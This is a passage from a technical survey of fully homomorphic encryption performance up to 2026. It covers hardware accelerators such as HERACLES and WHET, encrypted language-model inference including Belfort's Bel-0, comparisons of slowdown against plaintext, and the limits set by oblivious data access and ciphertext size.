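With the settings Kim and colleagues use, a ciphertext takes up to 24 megabytes and an evaluation key up to 60. One ciphertext and one key of those sizes would nearly fill the 98-megabyte cache of an RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics processor (GPU), and each rotation distance normally needs its own key.

Choi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theodosian*, measured how data transfer limits bootstrapping speed on the RTX 5090. The best existing library bootstrapped 32,768 numbers in 22.1 milliseconds. They calculated that moving the necessary data through the cache would take 8.8 milliseconds even if the arithmetic took no time. By reusing data in the cache and overlapping different kinds of transfer, they cut the total to 15.2 milliseconds, 1.73 times that minimum. A better algorithm then reduced it to 12.8 milliseconds. The *PP-STAT* test took 43.5 seconds to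 bootstrap as many numbers, so GPUs have cut the time by a factor of thousands, though the two tests may have used different parameters.

Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues (2026), in *FHECore*, give arithmetic more weight. After reducing memory traffic with known techniques, they found that NTTs took 66 percent of the running time on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU. That figure doesn't establish that arithmetic was the bottleneck, because a slow step may be mostly waiting for data, as the NTTs were on the RTX 5090. Their better evidence is a simulation in which adding a unit for arithmetic on remainders to an A100 made whole programs run 2.12 times faster. Existing GPUs have no such unit. Their fastest circuits multiply short numbers, such as 8-bit ones, so programmers have to split FHE's longer numbers into pieces and reassemble the results. This splitting and reassembly can take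 nearly 40 percent of the NTT's time.

Arithmetic still matters on some chips, but for large programs the main bottleneck is moving data to and from storage. *Rosemary* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current FHE systems spend 71 to 85 percent of their running time on these transfers. The evidence for this range is mixed. The paper's own performance model of an accelerator running an image-recognition network, starting with empty memory, gives about 70 to 75 percent. The 85 percent comes from an earlier study of a GPU system, and another study found 57 percent on an ordinary processor. A program whose data fit in memory avoids most of these transfers, but *Rosemary* cites estimates of about 1.5 terabytes of data for BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, and 112 terabytes for Llama3-8B, a 2024 model with roughly 70 times as many parameters.

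If storage takes 75 percent of a program's running time, infinitely fast arithmetic would make the program only 1.33 times faster. Wang and colleagues therefore propose putting a small FHE processor inside the solid-state drive. In a search of an encrypted database, the drive would compare every record with the query and send only the results to the main accelerator, which would sort them. They calculate that this design would be 3.7 times faster on average than earlier FHE accelerators.

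### Designs that are half memory

Chip designers had run into the same problem earlier. The best-known academic designs are F1 and BTS from 2021, CraterLake and ARK from 2022, and SHARP from 2023. All five are simulated designs that nobody has manufactured, so their speeds are predictions.

*BTS* showed that fetching evaluation keys from outside the chip can take so long that it cancels the benefit of faster arithmetic. One remedy is to reuse keys. A server that needs a vector rotated by one, two and three places can load three keys, or load only the key for one place and apply it three times. *ARK* (2022) combines such reuse with generating some data on the chip instead of fetching it. Designers can also halve the stored size of a key, because half of it is random numbers that the chip can regenerate from a short seed.

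These designs still need a great deal of on-chip memory. According to Kim and colleagues, ARK uses 54.8 percent of its area for 588 megabytes of memory, and SHARP uses 48.9 percent for about 200 megabytes. A more recent design, FAST, uses 43.7 percent for 281 megabytes.

WHET, which Kim and colleagues presented in June 2026, reduces the need for this memory by changing the algorithm. They focused on the first of the two encrypted Fourier transforms in CKKS bootstrapping, which takes 60 percent of bootstrapping time on their reference design. This transform multiplies the encrypted vector by a matrix, and each non-zero diagonal of the matrix requires a rotation. With 16 diagonals, the obvious method takes 15 rotations, while a standard trick takes only six. But the trick requires the chip to store four intermediate ciphertexts. With the output, that makes five ciphertexts of 24 megabytes each,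 and a 60-megabyte key brings the total to 180 megabytes, not counting working space for key switching.

The trick saves arithmetic but uses more memory, so it is a poor choice for a chip that is short of memory. Kim and colleagues instead split the matrix into more factors with fewer diagonals each, so the chip doesn't need the trick. They also found repeating patterns in the matrix that let them store parts of it in a thirty-second of the space. With both methods and a few hardware changes, the chip would run 1.84 times faster on average than their reference design, an improved SHARP, with less memory and a smaller area. It would also be the first to refresh 32,768 numbers in CKKS in under a millisecond.

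### Intel's HERACLES

The DPRIVE teams were meant to produce working hardware. The team led by Galois designed BASALISC, a 150-square-millimetre chip for BGV. In their conference talk *BASALISC*, Geelen, Van Beirendonck and colleagues (2023) listed a 10,000-fold speedup over reference software. The next phase of the design included hardware emulation.

Intel got as far as manufacturing a chip, HERACLES, which it demonstrated in February 2026 at ISSCC, a leading chip-design conference. daily.dev's *Intel's Heracles chip speeds up FHE computing*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes it as the largest FHE research chip so far. Intel made it on its 3-nanometre process, with 64 cores in an 8-by-8 grid and 48 gigabytes of fast memory alongside. Three synchronised instruction streams keep data moving while the cores compute.

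In Intel's tests of seven basic FHE operations, HERACLES was 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon W7-3455 server processor, according to 3DTested's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*. HERACLES runs at 1.2 GHz, less than half the Xeon's clock speed. It is faster because it does far more arithmetic at once, in 8,192 parallel lanes, and supplies them with data fast enough to keep up.

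In the live demonstration, a voter checked that an election database had recorded her ballot correctly, without revealing her query. This took 14 microseconds on HERACLES and 15 milliseconds on the Xeon. Checking 100 million ballots would take 23 minutes on HERACLES and 17 days on the Xeon. The speedup of about 1,070 is at the bottom of Intel's range, and both chips ran the query under FHE. If looking up a ballot in plaintext takes 100 nanoseconds, roughly one access to main memory, the encrypted query on HERACLES still takes 140 times as long.

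HERACLES fell short of Intel's 2021 forecast by a factor of 18 to 93. Whether it met DARPA's goal is less clear. Dividing Rondeau's millionfold slowdown by the measured speedups leaves a slowdown of 180 to 930, far above ten. But Wang and colleagues put the slowdown of FHE on ordinary processors at 10,000 to 100,000, which the same speedups would reduce to between 2 and 93. Neither calculation is reliable, because the speedups are for basic operations on one machine and the slowdowns are for other computations on other machines. A fair test would run a whole program under encryption on HERACLES and the same program in plaintext on a comparable chip.

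Intel has not announced plans to sell HERACLES.

### Reprogrammable chips and a hosted service

Developers who don't want to wait for a custom chip can use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture. FPGAs are slower than custom chips and have little memory. *FAB* (2022), an early FPGA design, could bootstrap.

Xu and colleagues built their accelerator on an Alveo U280, an FPGA with 43 megabytes of on-chip memory. They used a newer method of key switching that needs fewer NTTs but larger keys, about 35 megabytes in their setting. The keys and intermediate results don't fit on the chip together, so the accelerator loads the keys in pieces while it computes. Neither the new method nor the standard one is always faster, so the accelerator switches between them as the remaining depth changes. It bootstraps 1.84 to 3.31 times faster than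 earlier FPGA designs.

FPGAs also power a commercial service. In April 2026, the start-up Niobium announced the Fog, a cloud platform on which customers run FHE programs and keep their own keys. SiliconANGLE's *Niobium brings fully encrypted AI workloads to the cloud with The Fog* (2026) reported that a launch was expected later in the year, and SecurityBrief US's *Niobium launches encrypted cloud platform for private AI* (2026) reported a private beta. The company opened the service to early partners in June, according to Salivio's *Niobium opens developer partner programme for The Fog* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reported Niobium's claim that its FPGA hardware has up to twice the FHE performance of any GPU or accelerator on the market.

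The programs that Niobium (2026) published for the Fog in October recognise handwritten digits, score credit card transactions for fraud, look for anomalies in network traffic, and check whether a name is on a list of up to a million entries. These jobs are useful but small, like the "small, but nontrivial models" that Kun (2026) uses to demonstrate a compiler in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*. Niobium is also developing a custom chip with the design company SEMIFIVE and Samsung's chip-making division. In February, Niobium (2026) said the chip was getting closer to being ready for manufacture.

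### From a speedup to a slowdown

The figures for these systems have very different baselines.

| System | Source | Speedup | Compared with | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASALISC | Geelen and colleagues | 10,000 | FHE reference software | Design |
| HERACLES | 3DTested | 1,074 to 5,547 | FHE operations on a 24-core Xeon | Measured on the chip |
| Theodosian | Choi and colleagues | 1.45 to 1.83 | Best earlier GPU library | Measured on a GPU |
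| FHECore | Daksha and colleagues | 2.12 | FHE on an unmodified A100 | Simulated |
| Adaptive key switching | Xu and colleagues | 1.84 to 3.31 | Earlier FPGA designs | Measured on an FPGA |
| WHET | Kim and colleagues | 1.84 | An improved SHARP | Proposed chip |
| Rosemary | Wang and colleagues | 3.7 | Earlier FHE accelerators | Proposed system |

All of these speedups are measured against other FHE implementations, not against plaintext computation. The speedups in the thousands come from moving FHE off general-purpose processors, which can happen only once. Later improvements over other accelerators have ranged from about 1.5-fold to 4-fold. These can't simply be multiplied together, because several remove the same memory traffic.

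WHET looks like the strongest support for the claim that hardware will close the gap. Kim and colleagues cite an image-recognition network that takes 1,447 seconds under FHE on an ordinary processor, over 30,000 times longer than in plaintext. The plaintext network therefore takes at most 48 milliseconds. They report that WHET runs their set of networks under FHE in 33.1 to 239 milliseconds. Even if the slowest time is for the same network, it is about five times the plaintext time, which would be within DARPA's goal.

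But that comparison runs the encrypted network on a large custom chip and the plaintext network on an ordinary processor. If a GPU runs the plaintext network 50 times faster than the processor does, the plaintext time falls to about 1 millisecond and the encrypted version is 250 times slower. The 1,447-second figure also comes from a program that used a single processor thread. Spread perfectly over 24 cores, the program would take about 60 seconds, and the chip's speedup over FHE on a processor would shrink from about 6,000-fold to 250-fold.

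Encrypted and plaintext computation can be roughly compared on similar GPUs. An A100 can perform up to 9.7 trillion double-precision operations per second on plaintext, according to Daksha and colleagues. In the 12.8 milliseconds that an RTX 5090 needs for one bootstrapping, an A100 could do 124 billion operations, or 3.8 million for each of the 32,768 numbers refreshed. If a refreshed ciphertext allows 11 multiplications in a row, as in *PP-STAT*, the bootstrapping time per encrypted multiplication equals that of about 340,000 plaintext operations. The practical ratio would be lower because few plaintext programs reach a chip's peak speed, but FHE on a GPU is clearly still much slower than plaintext computation.

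A custom FHE chip can reduce the overhead because it speeds up NTTs and key switching without speeding up plaintext programs. Wang and colleagues estimate that custom designs have cut the overhead to between 100-fold and 10,000-fold, still 10 to 1,000 times DARPA's goal. The overhead is also getting harder to reduce for neural networks, the application most of these designers have in mind. Chip makers keep adding 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic to GPUs, which speeds up plaintext networks but is poorly suited to the long whole numbers that FHE needs.

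## How large the slowdown is in 2026

Chip designers mostly compare one FHE system with another, but measuring the slowdown requires running the same program on both encrypted and plaintext data. Kun did this in September 2026 with programs built by HEIR, Google's open-source compiler, which converts a trained neural network into a program that works on encrypted inputs.

### Google's four demonstrations

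The simplest program scores credit card transactions for fraud. Its three-layer network turns 82 numbers about a transaction into two scores, one for fraud and one for no fraud. On one processor thread, the program took 2.02 seconds on encrypted data and 0.52 milliseconds on plaintext, a 4,000-fold slowdown. The client took 19 milliseconds to encrypt the transaction and half a millisecond to decrypt the scores.

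Kun notes that the conditions were favourable. The input fits in a single ciphertext, and the network is shallow enough to finish without bootstrapping. The 2 seconds exclude the network connection, generating and uploading each user's keys, and about 0.6 seconds of preparation that the server does once per model. The encrypted program also lost about 2 bits of precision. A programmer can recover that precision by accepting a slower program, but Kun says that making this trade well still takes FHE expertise.

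The plaintext time is also longer than it needs to be, which makes FHE's slowdown look smaller. The network needs only about 19,000 multiplications, which a modern processor core can do in a few microseconds, so most of the half millisecond is probably the fixed overhead of calling a general machine-learning library. Compared with a plaintext program written for speed, FHE could be several hundred thousand times slower.

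The other three programs are larger and need 60 to 90 GiB of memory, several times what an ordinary laptop has. An anomaly detector for network traffic takes 30 seconds, a recommender takes 5 minutes, and a ten-layer network that recognises a spoken trigger word takes 20 minutes. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) presents the recommender as a way for a cloud service to suggest content without seeing anything about the user.

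The recommender shows how much the baseline matters. In plaintext it takes 10 milliseconds on a CPU, so the encrypted version is 30,000 times slower on the same kind of hardware. Kun's colleagues who are connecting HEIR to GPUs cut the encrypted time to about 500 milliseconds on a GPU similar to Nvidia's H100. Kun calculates a slowdown of 50 by comparing that GPU time with the 10 milliseconds on a CPU.

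That figure is right for a user who only cares about the wait, but it doesn't measure what encryption costs, because the encrypted recommender runs on a GPU and the plaintext one on a processor core. If the GPU rents for 50 times the price of the core, the encrypted recommendation costs 2,500 times as much. A company with many users could also run the plaintext recommender on the GPU and serve them in large batches, which would widen the cost gap further. The developers had also adapted this recommender specifically for FHE, so a company that didn't need encryption may have chosen a different one.

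Kun's own verdict is that for some small problems the times could be called "reasonable if you squint".

### Running a language model under encryption

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, each list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Every layer multiplies the lists by fixed tables of weights, combines information from different tokens in a step called attention, and applies functions that involve exponentials, divisions and square roots.

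*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each part of a language model runs in CKKS. The server knows the weights, so it multiplies ciphertexts by plaintext numbers, which takes relatively little computation. Attention multiplies ciphertexts by each other. Polynomials have to replace the remaining functions, and a polynomial that must be accurate over a wider range of inputs needs a higher degree, and so more computation. A few numbers in language models are far larger than the rest, which widens the range the polynomials must cover. The implementation therefore uses weights that were rotated in advance to spread the large values over many positions.

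Much of the remaining time depends on how the programmer arranges numbers in the ciphertexts. Preparing one layer's weights for multiplication took 30 seconds with a layout taken from THOR, an earlier system. Fan and colleagues cut this to 1 second with a layout that reuses prepared weights. On one H100, the whole model processed 128 tokens in 366 seconds with the new layout, compared with 1,652 seconds with THOR's.

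Other groups have gone faster. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) built Cerium, a system that spreads FHE programs over several GPUs. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compiler to split the work automatically. The table also includes BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, and Bel-0, a public demonstration by the start-up Belfort. The A100, H100 and B200 are successive generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

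| Source | Model | Hardware | Time for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-Base | One A100 | 602 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | One A100 | 24.6 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | Eight H100s | 4.94 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Nvidia GPUs | 134 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s |
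| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| Belfort | Llama 3.1 8B, up to 128 tokens | Eight B200s | 4.8 s |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison. You et al. used THOR's published program with the same packing, polynomials and encryption settings on the same type of GPU, and better compilation alone made it 24.5 times faster.

Adding GPUs helps less. Eight H100s processed the Llama prompt only 3.7 times as fast as one, so each answer used more than twice as much GPU time. The GPUs spend part of that time exchanging pieces of ciphertexts. A single bootstrapping took exactly as long on eight RTX 4090s as on one. These are consumer GPUs with slow connections between the cards.

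Apart from Belfort's, the Llama times cover only the reading of a prompt, and the papers don't compare them with plaintext times. A lower limit for the plaintext time can be calculated from the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 16 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so it needs at least 4.8 milliseconds to read them once. The 94.5 seconds that You and colleagues report on the same GPU is about 20,000 times that. Plaintext software doesn't reach the limit in practice, so the true slowdown is somewhat smaller.

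### Accuracy and the client's share of the work

Fan and colleagues checked accuracy with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, where lower is better. Replacing the exact functions with polynomials raised it slightly, from 12.67 to 12.79, on a small sample of 1,016 tokens. But they ran that test in plaintext. Their paper doesn't report perplexity for the encrypted run, so it doesn't show how much the noise and the bootstrapping add.

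In this system, the client only has to split the prompt into tokens, look up the list of numbers for each token, encrypt the lists and later decrypt the result. Methods that divide the computation between several parties can also run models of this size, but the client or a second server has to exchange data with the main server throughout the run.

Writing an answer is harder than reading a prompt, because the model has to choose a token, append it and run again. If the client chooses the token, it must decrypt and re-encrypt data each time. The server can instead pick the most likely token under encryption by finding the largest of 128,256 encrypted scores. *MOAI* (2026) gives a GPU time of 2.5 seconds for this step. The layers take much longer. For a single-token input, the operations the paper lists for one layer add up to 24 seconds, or about 13 minutes for all 32 layers.

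Running less of the computation under FHE also saves time. Lu lists a face-recognition system that takes 0.2 seconds, but only its last two layers run under FHE. A publicly available network, FaceNet, does the rest in plaintext, presumably on the user's device, since the server must not see the photograph. This works only if the model's owner is willing to give most of it away and the device is powerful enough to run that part.

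### Bel-0

On November 30, 2026, Belfort, a spin-off of the cryptography group at KU Leuven in Belgium, opened Bel-0 to the public. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200 GPUs and chooses every token under encryption, so the client only has to send one encrypted prompt and decrypt the answer. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) gives its speed as two tokens per second, and the company's limitations page gives the more exact figure of 1.7. At that rate, a 100-token answer takes about a minute.

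*Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than the same model in plaintext and 20 times faster than Sylph, the best academic prototype, which produced one token every 12 seconds. In a test on 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different token from the plaintext model in 0.028 percent of cases. At that rate, a 100-token answer would have about a 3 percent chance of containing at least one different token. This is stronger evidence of accuracy than Fan and colleagues offer, because Belfort tested the encrypted model itself.

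A slowdown of 70 implies a plaintext speed of about 120 tokens per second. By the memory calculation above, a single H100 could in principle produce about 200, so the baseline is not especially fast. It is also the speed for a single user. A plaintext server reads each weight from memory once and uses it for dozens of users at the same time, which hardly slows any of them down.

The gap is much larger in cost than in speed. Faisal quotes 5.6 million tokens per dollar for the plaintext model and 2,800 for Bel-0, a 2,000-fold difference, although the same article also gives a figure of "more than 600 times". The 2,800 is an estimate for a future version in which several users share one B200, according to Belfort's *Current limitations*. The preview handles one request at a time on eight B200s. If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, the preview produces about 190 tokens per dollar, and the ratio is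 close to 30,000.

Belfort is unusually open about the other limits:

- A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and prompt and answer together at most 513. Bel-0 remembers nothing between requests, so a follow-up question starts a new conversation.
- All users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who intercepts a ciphertext can read it, so the preview is suitable only for test data.
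- With separate keys, each user has to upload about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys once, which takes an hour at 100 megabits per second. The server has to store them, so a thousand users would need 45 terabytes.
- The server could run a different model from the one it promised, and the client would have no proof either way.

The public version of Bel-0 uses a shared key, so it has the slowdown of FHE without its protection. Belfort chose a shared key so that it would need to store only one set of evaluation keys, and testers have run Bel-0 with their own keys. Network traffic is less of a problem. An encrypted prompt adds about half a megabyte, which is roughly a thousand times the size of the text but still smaller than a photograph.

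### Timings from 2011 to 2026

Few tasks have been timed often enough to show a trend, and none of them is a program that a customer would pay for. The table combines figures from earlier implementations with those above. Gentry and Halevi announced their half-hour refresh in 2010 and published the full paper in 2011. (Lu's timeline lists it under 2009, when nobody had yet run the scheme.)

| Task | 2011–2012 | 2015–2018 | 2024–2026 |
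|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshing one bit | 30 min (2011) | 0.69 s (2015), 52 ms (2016) | 3.8 ms (2024), 1.8 ms (2025) |
| AES, shortest wait | 36 hours (2012) | 4 min (2015) | 11.5 s (2025) |
| AES, least time per block | 5 min (2012) | 2 s (2015) | 14.4 ms (2025) |
| CKKS refresh, per packed number | – | 1.1 s, then 0.01 s (2018) | 1.3 ms on a processor, 0.0004 ms on a GPU (2025) |
| BERT-Base, one input, one A100 | – | – | 602 s (2025), 24.6 s (2026) |
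| 8-billion-parameter Llama, one prompt | – | – | 134 s (2025), 4.8 s (2026) |

The first row is the longest series and the easiest to interpret, because every test ran the same task on an ordinary processor. The security levels still differ, since only the later tests were designed for a known level.

No single program achieves both 2025 AES figures, since the first belongs to a TFHE program and the second to a CKKS program. The last step in the CKKS row is mostly a change from CPUs to GPUs. The Llama row mixes two versions of the model and different numbers and generations of GPUs, so its 28-fold improvement is weak evidence of better algorithms.

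Comparisons within a single paper can also mislead. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text with models up to Llama-3-8B, compares itself with THOR, *MOAI* and a third system, NEXUS. It estimates the rivals' times without running them, by multiplying the number of operations each method needs in theory by the average time per operation on its own machine. This removes differences in hardware, but it also ignores memory traffic and the quality of the code, and You and colleagues gained a factor of 24.5 from the code alone. *Cachemir*'s own total is also an estimate, based on measurements of separate modules.

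### The forecasts of 2009

The first row of the table is the best available check on Gentry's trillionfold slowdown for web search and Schneier's 40-year forecast, although it measures single gates, not whole searches. Schneier expected a trillionfold improvement, which requires 40 doublings, to take 40 years. The row shows a millionfold improvement, or half of those doublings, in about 15 years, which is somewhat ahead of his schedule.

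He was wrong about the cause. Better algorithms brought most of the gain, on single processor cores that became only a few times faster.

But extending the line to 2040 would be a mistake, because progress has slowed. The time for one bit fell 35,000-fold between 2011 and 2016, halving every four months. From 2016 to 2025 it fell only 29-fold, taking almost two years to halve.

If the millionfold gain per gate carries over fully to a search that has to process every page, the trillionfold slowdown Gentry estimated for search falls to a millionfold. A query that ordinarily takes a fifth of a second would then take a little over two days.

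Schneier was too pessimistic when he said encrypted spam filters would not come in his lifetime, at least for small filters. One about the size of Google's fraud detector would need a few seconds per message on one processor thread, and even Bel-0 could classify a short email. IBM's promise that computer vendors would be able to "fully analyze" encrypted data has not come true in general. A vendor can run a modest model on encrypted data if it has enough memory and the client accepts the slowdown.

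Gentry's forecast that algorithms would improve quickly and shallow functions would become practical first has held up best. The fraud detector computes a shallow function, and it has the lowest slowdown of Google's demonstrations when the encrypted and unencrypted versions both run on a processor.

### Larger programs

In 2012 AES was an ambitious test for FHE. Since then the programs people most want to run on other people's computers have become much larger, and AI models have grown the most. Llama-3-8B is far larger than BERT-Base but small by late-2026 standards, and Belfort concedes that it falls far short of the best current models in reasoning and knowledge.

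The exact sizes of the largest AI models are mostly secret, but some developers put the size in the model's name. In December 2026, SvelteBench, a leaderboard for programming tasks, listed a model called qwen3.8-2.4t-a95b. By the usual naming convention, it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. A server running it on unencrypted data therefore does about 12 times as much work per token as one running Llama 3.1 8B.

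An encrypted server would probably have to do far more computation. The token determines which parameters such a model uses, so a server that can't see the token can't tell which ones are needed. As with any branch in a circuit, it has to compute every alternative and select the right one under encryption. That means working through all 2.4 trillion parameters, 300 times as many as in Llama 3.1 8B. If Bel-0's time per token grew in proportion, it would rise from 0.6 seconds to about three minutes. Using only some of the parameters for each token makes very large models practical in plaintext, but it saves no computation here unless the server learns which parameters each token uses, which would leak information about the text.

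Many current models write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before they answer. At 1.7 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens would take 98 minutes. Bel-0 stops at 513 tokens, because the data it stores for earlier tokens has to stay in GPU memory and grows with each new one.

Belfort plans to build models with 27 and 70 billion parameters next. According to Faisal, the first, due in 2027, will have fewer and wider layers than usual to suit encrypted computation. De Poorter aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029. That is easier than matching the price of a plaintext model in the cloud, because a company's own GPUs sit idle for much of the day.

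## Why the overhead persists: the unavoidable part and the reducible part

Part of the slowdown comes from secrecy, because a server that must learn nothing about the data can't take the shortcuts that make ordinary programs fast. Better chips don't change that. The rest comes from the size of the ciphertexts and the work of keeping their noise down. Nobody has proved that either source of overhead has to be large.

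### Shortcuts the server can't take

An ordinary program finds a name in a sorted list of a million by binary search. It compares the name with the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. Twenty look-ups are enough, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

A server can't do this on encrypted data. Gentry argued in his 2010 article that the server has to read every input, because skipping one would reveal that it is irrelevant to the answer. If the server could ignore the second half of the list and still return the right entry, its operator would know that the name is in the first half. Skipping entries at random doesn't help, because the server would often miss the right one.

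The search therefore takes a million reads instead of 20. That would be a 50,000-fold slowdown even if every encrypted operation were as fast as a plain one. With a billion entries, the search takes a billion reads instead of 30, a 33-million-fold slowdown. This part of the overhead grows with the data, so no single figure for FHE's slowdown can include it.

Programs that already use all their data do not have to read more of it under encryption. Averaging a million loans requires reading all of them, whether or not they are encrypted. Most neural networks also use every weight for every input. Some models save computation by using only some of their weights for each token, but encryption removes that saving.

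Loops have the same problem. A program that looks for the first match in a list has to continue to the end, because stopping would reveal where the match was. A loop that usually needs 10 rounds but can need 1,000 has to run all 1,000 every time.

The client must also fix the size of the answer in advance. In Gentry's example, a user who wants all her files containing certain keywords has to specify how much data to return, perhaps one megabyte. The server cuts off the result if too many files match and pads it with zeros if too few do. It can't fit the size to the result without learning how much data matched.

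A client can recover some speed by revealing some information to the server. Gentry noted that if she tells the server that the files she wants are in a certain 1 percent of her data, the server's work falls by a factor of 100. The search of a million entries then takes 10,000 reads, still 500 times as many as binary search.

### Preparing the data in advance

Gentry wrote that random-access shortcuts "cannot work if the data is encrypted". This is true if the server stores the entries one by one. *Doubly Efficient Private Information Retrieval and Fully Homomorphic RAM Computation* (Lin, Mook and Wichs, 2022) avoids the problem by having the server first convert its database into a structure in which each stored number depends on many entries. The locations the server reads then don't reveal which entry the client wants.

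The simplest structure of this kind is a table that lists the reply to every possible encrypted query. The server could answer with a single look-up and would learn nothing about the query, because it is encrypted. But the table would be too large to store, because even a 1,000-bit query has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, and FHE ciphertexts are longer than 1,000 bits. Lin and colleagues get a similar effect from smaller tables.

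1. The server writes the position of each entry as a short row of digits. It then finds a polynomial whose value at those digits is the entry.
2. The client encrypts the digits of the position she wants. She uses an older type of ring-LWE scheme, in which the server can evaluate a polynomial on hidden numbers just by inserting the ciphertexts into it. The result is an encryption of the entry.
3. The polynomial has as many coefficients as the database has entries, so evaluating it directly would mean reading them all. The server instead uses a method by Kiran Kedlaya and Christopher Umans. It tabulates the polynomial's values modulo many small primes in advance, looks up one value in each table, and combines the remainders into the answer.

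For a database of N entries, preparing and storing the tables takes time and space on the order of N^(1+ε), for any positive constant ε. Each query then takes time that grows only as a power of log N. The server prepares the tables once, without any key, and can use them for every client. Security depends on the ring-LWE problem being hard.

Lin and colleagues extended this to whole programs. The server runs the program under FHE, and whenever the program needs a memory location, the encrypted address is the query. If the data are secret too, the client masks them with random-looking bits before preparing the tables and gives the server an encrypted key for removing the mask. A program of at most T steps then takes about T^(1+ε) steps, multiplied by a power of the logarithm of the data size. If the same program is converted to a circuit, it can take T² steps, because each step might use any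 memory cell. The server must still run for the maximum number of steps, and the proof also assumes circular security.

The weakness is storage. Henzinger and Ragavan (2025) calculated in *Two-Server Private Information Retrieval in Sublinear Time and Quasilinear Space* that the tables for a 2-gigabyte database would take more than 2 million terabytes, a billion times the size of the database. The hard drives alone would cost about $20 million.

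*Towards Making Doubly-Efficient PIR Practical* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later construction, from 2025, would need 733 terabytes for a database of 2²³ (8.4 million) entries. The construction's query time grows much more slowly than the database, but at this size it would make more than 2³⁷ reads, over 16,000 times as many as a scan of the whole database.

Xiao and colleagues reduced the storage to 171 gigabytes. Their server answers 5,461 queries in one batch using 2²⁴ reads, or about 3,000 per query. The batch takes 112 seconds, an average of 21 milliseconds per query, but no individual answer arrives that quickly.

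Methods with less overhead work under narrower conditions. Henzinger and Ragavan's method uses two servers and no FHE, and it keeps the query secret as long as the servers don't share what they receive. It handles 3,804 queries per second on the 2-gigabyte database, about ten times as many as a method that reads the whole database for each query. *Doubly-Efficient Secret-Key PIR with Low Storage Overhead* (Chen, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one server, but every user must have the secret key. This suits a company searching its own records better than a public search engine. Its security also rests on newer assumptions than ring-LWE.

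| Method | Database | Server storage | Reads per query | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 2 GB | Over 2,000,000 TB | A power of log N | One server, any client |
| Xiao and colleagues | 8.4 million entries | 171 GB | About 3,000 | Batches of 5,461 queries |
| Henzinger and Ragavan | 2 GB | 1 TB | 0.7 MB | Two servers that don't collude |
| Chen and colleagues | 37 GB | 155 GB | Under 0.6 MB | Users share a secret key |

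### Ciphertext size

Even a program that needs no shortcuts has to work on data that encryption has made much larger. At 128-bit security, deep computations need polynomials with 16,384 to 65,536 coefficients, according to *ABC-FHE* (2025). A ciphertext of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients of 1,700 bits each takes up about 28 megabytes. It can hold 32,768 values, or 850 bytes per value when full. If each value takes 4 bytes in plaintext, the encrypted data is 212 times larger when the ciphertext is full and 7 million times larger when it holds only one value.

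Large ciphertexts also require more arithmetic. Multiplying two of them starts with four polynomial products. If the hardware splits each 1,700-bit coefficient into remainders modulo 54 primes, these products take 4 × 65,536 × 54 small multiplications, about 14 million. That is 432 for each packed value, compared with one in a plaintext program. These figures leave out key switching and bootstrapping, as well as the time chips spend moving the data to and from memory.

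Uploads can be much smaller than 850 bytes per value. One of the two polynomials in a fresh ciphertext is random, so the client can send a short seed from which the server regenerates it. The client can also encrypt with a much smaller modulus. With 60 bits per coefficient and a seed, the upload is about half a megabyte, or 15 bytes per value. But a ciphertext with such a small modulus leaves almost no room for multiplication, so the server has to do the extra work of bootstrapping it first.

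Hybrid schemes reduce the upload further. The client encrypts her data with an ordinary cipher and sends it to the server, which removes that encryption under FHE, as in the AES benchmark. The ciphertexts return to full size once the server converts them.

With AES, the hybrid method is slower than sending the data directly over a fast connection. Sending one megabyte of 4-byte values directly, at 850 bytes each, means uploading about 220 megabytes, which takes 18 seconds at 100 megabits per second. With the hybrid method, she uploads one megabyte, but the server then needs 15 minutes to remove the AES layer, even at 14.4 milliseconds per 16-byte block, the best amortised time in Lu's comparison. The method makes more sense for a sensor with a weak radio link, or for an archive that the server stores for years and rarely uses.

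Cryptographers have therefore designed ciphers whose encryption is easier to remove under FHE, such as PASTA, HERA and Rubato. Abdinasibfar, Nuoskala and Michalas wrote in *HHE Kombat* (2026) that the field still had no common method of evaluation. They measured the running time and memory use of 19 open-source frameworks in 218 benchmarks, and separated settings meant to give 128-bit security from weaker ones because lower security can make a cipher faster. For some settings in the 128-bit group, the evidence for that security level is the designers' own claim.

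That is a reason for caution, because these ciphers are much younger than AES. *The HHE Land*, a survey by the same three researchers, found that most hybrid schemes met the theoretical requirements for security but remained vulnerable to practical attacks.

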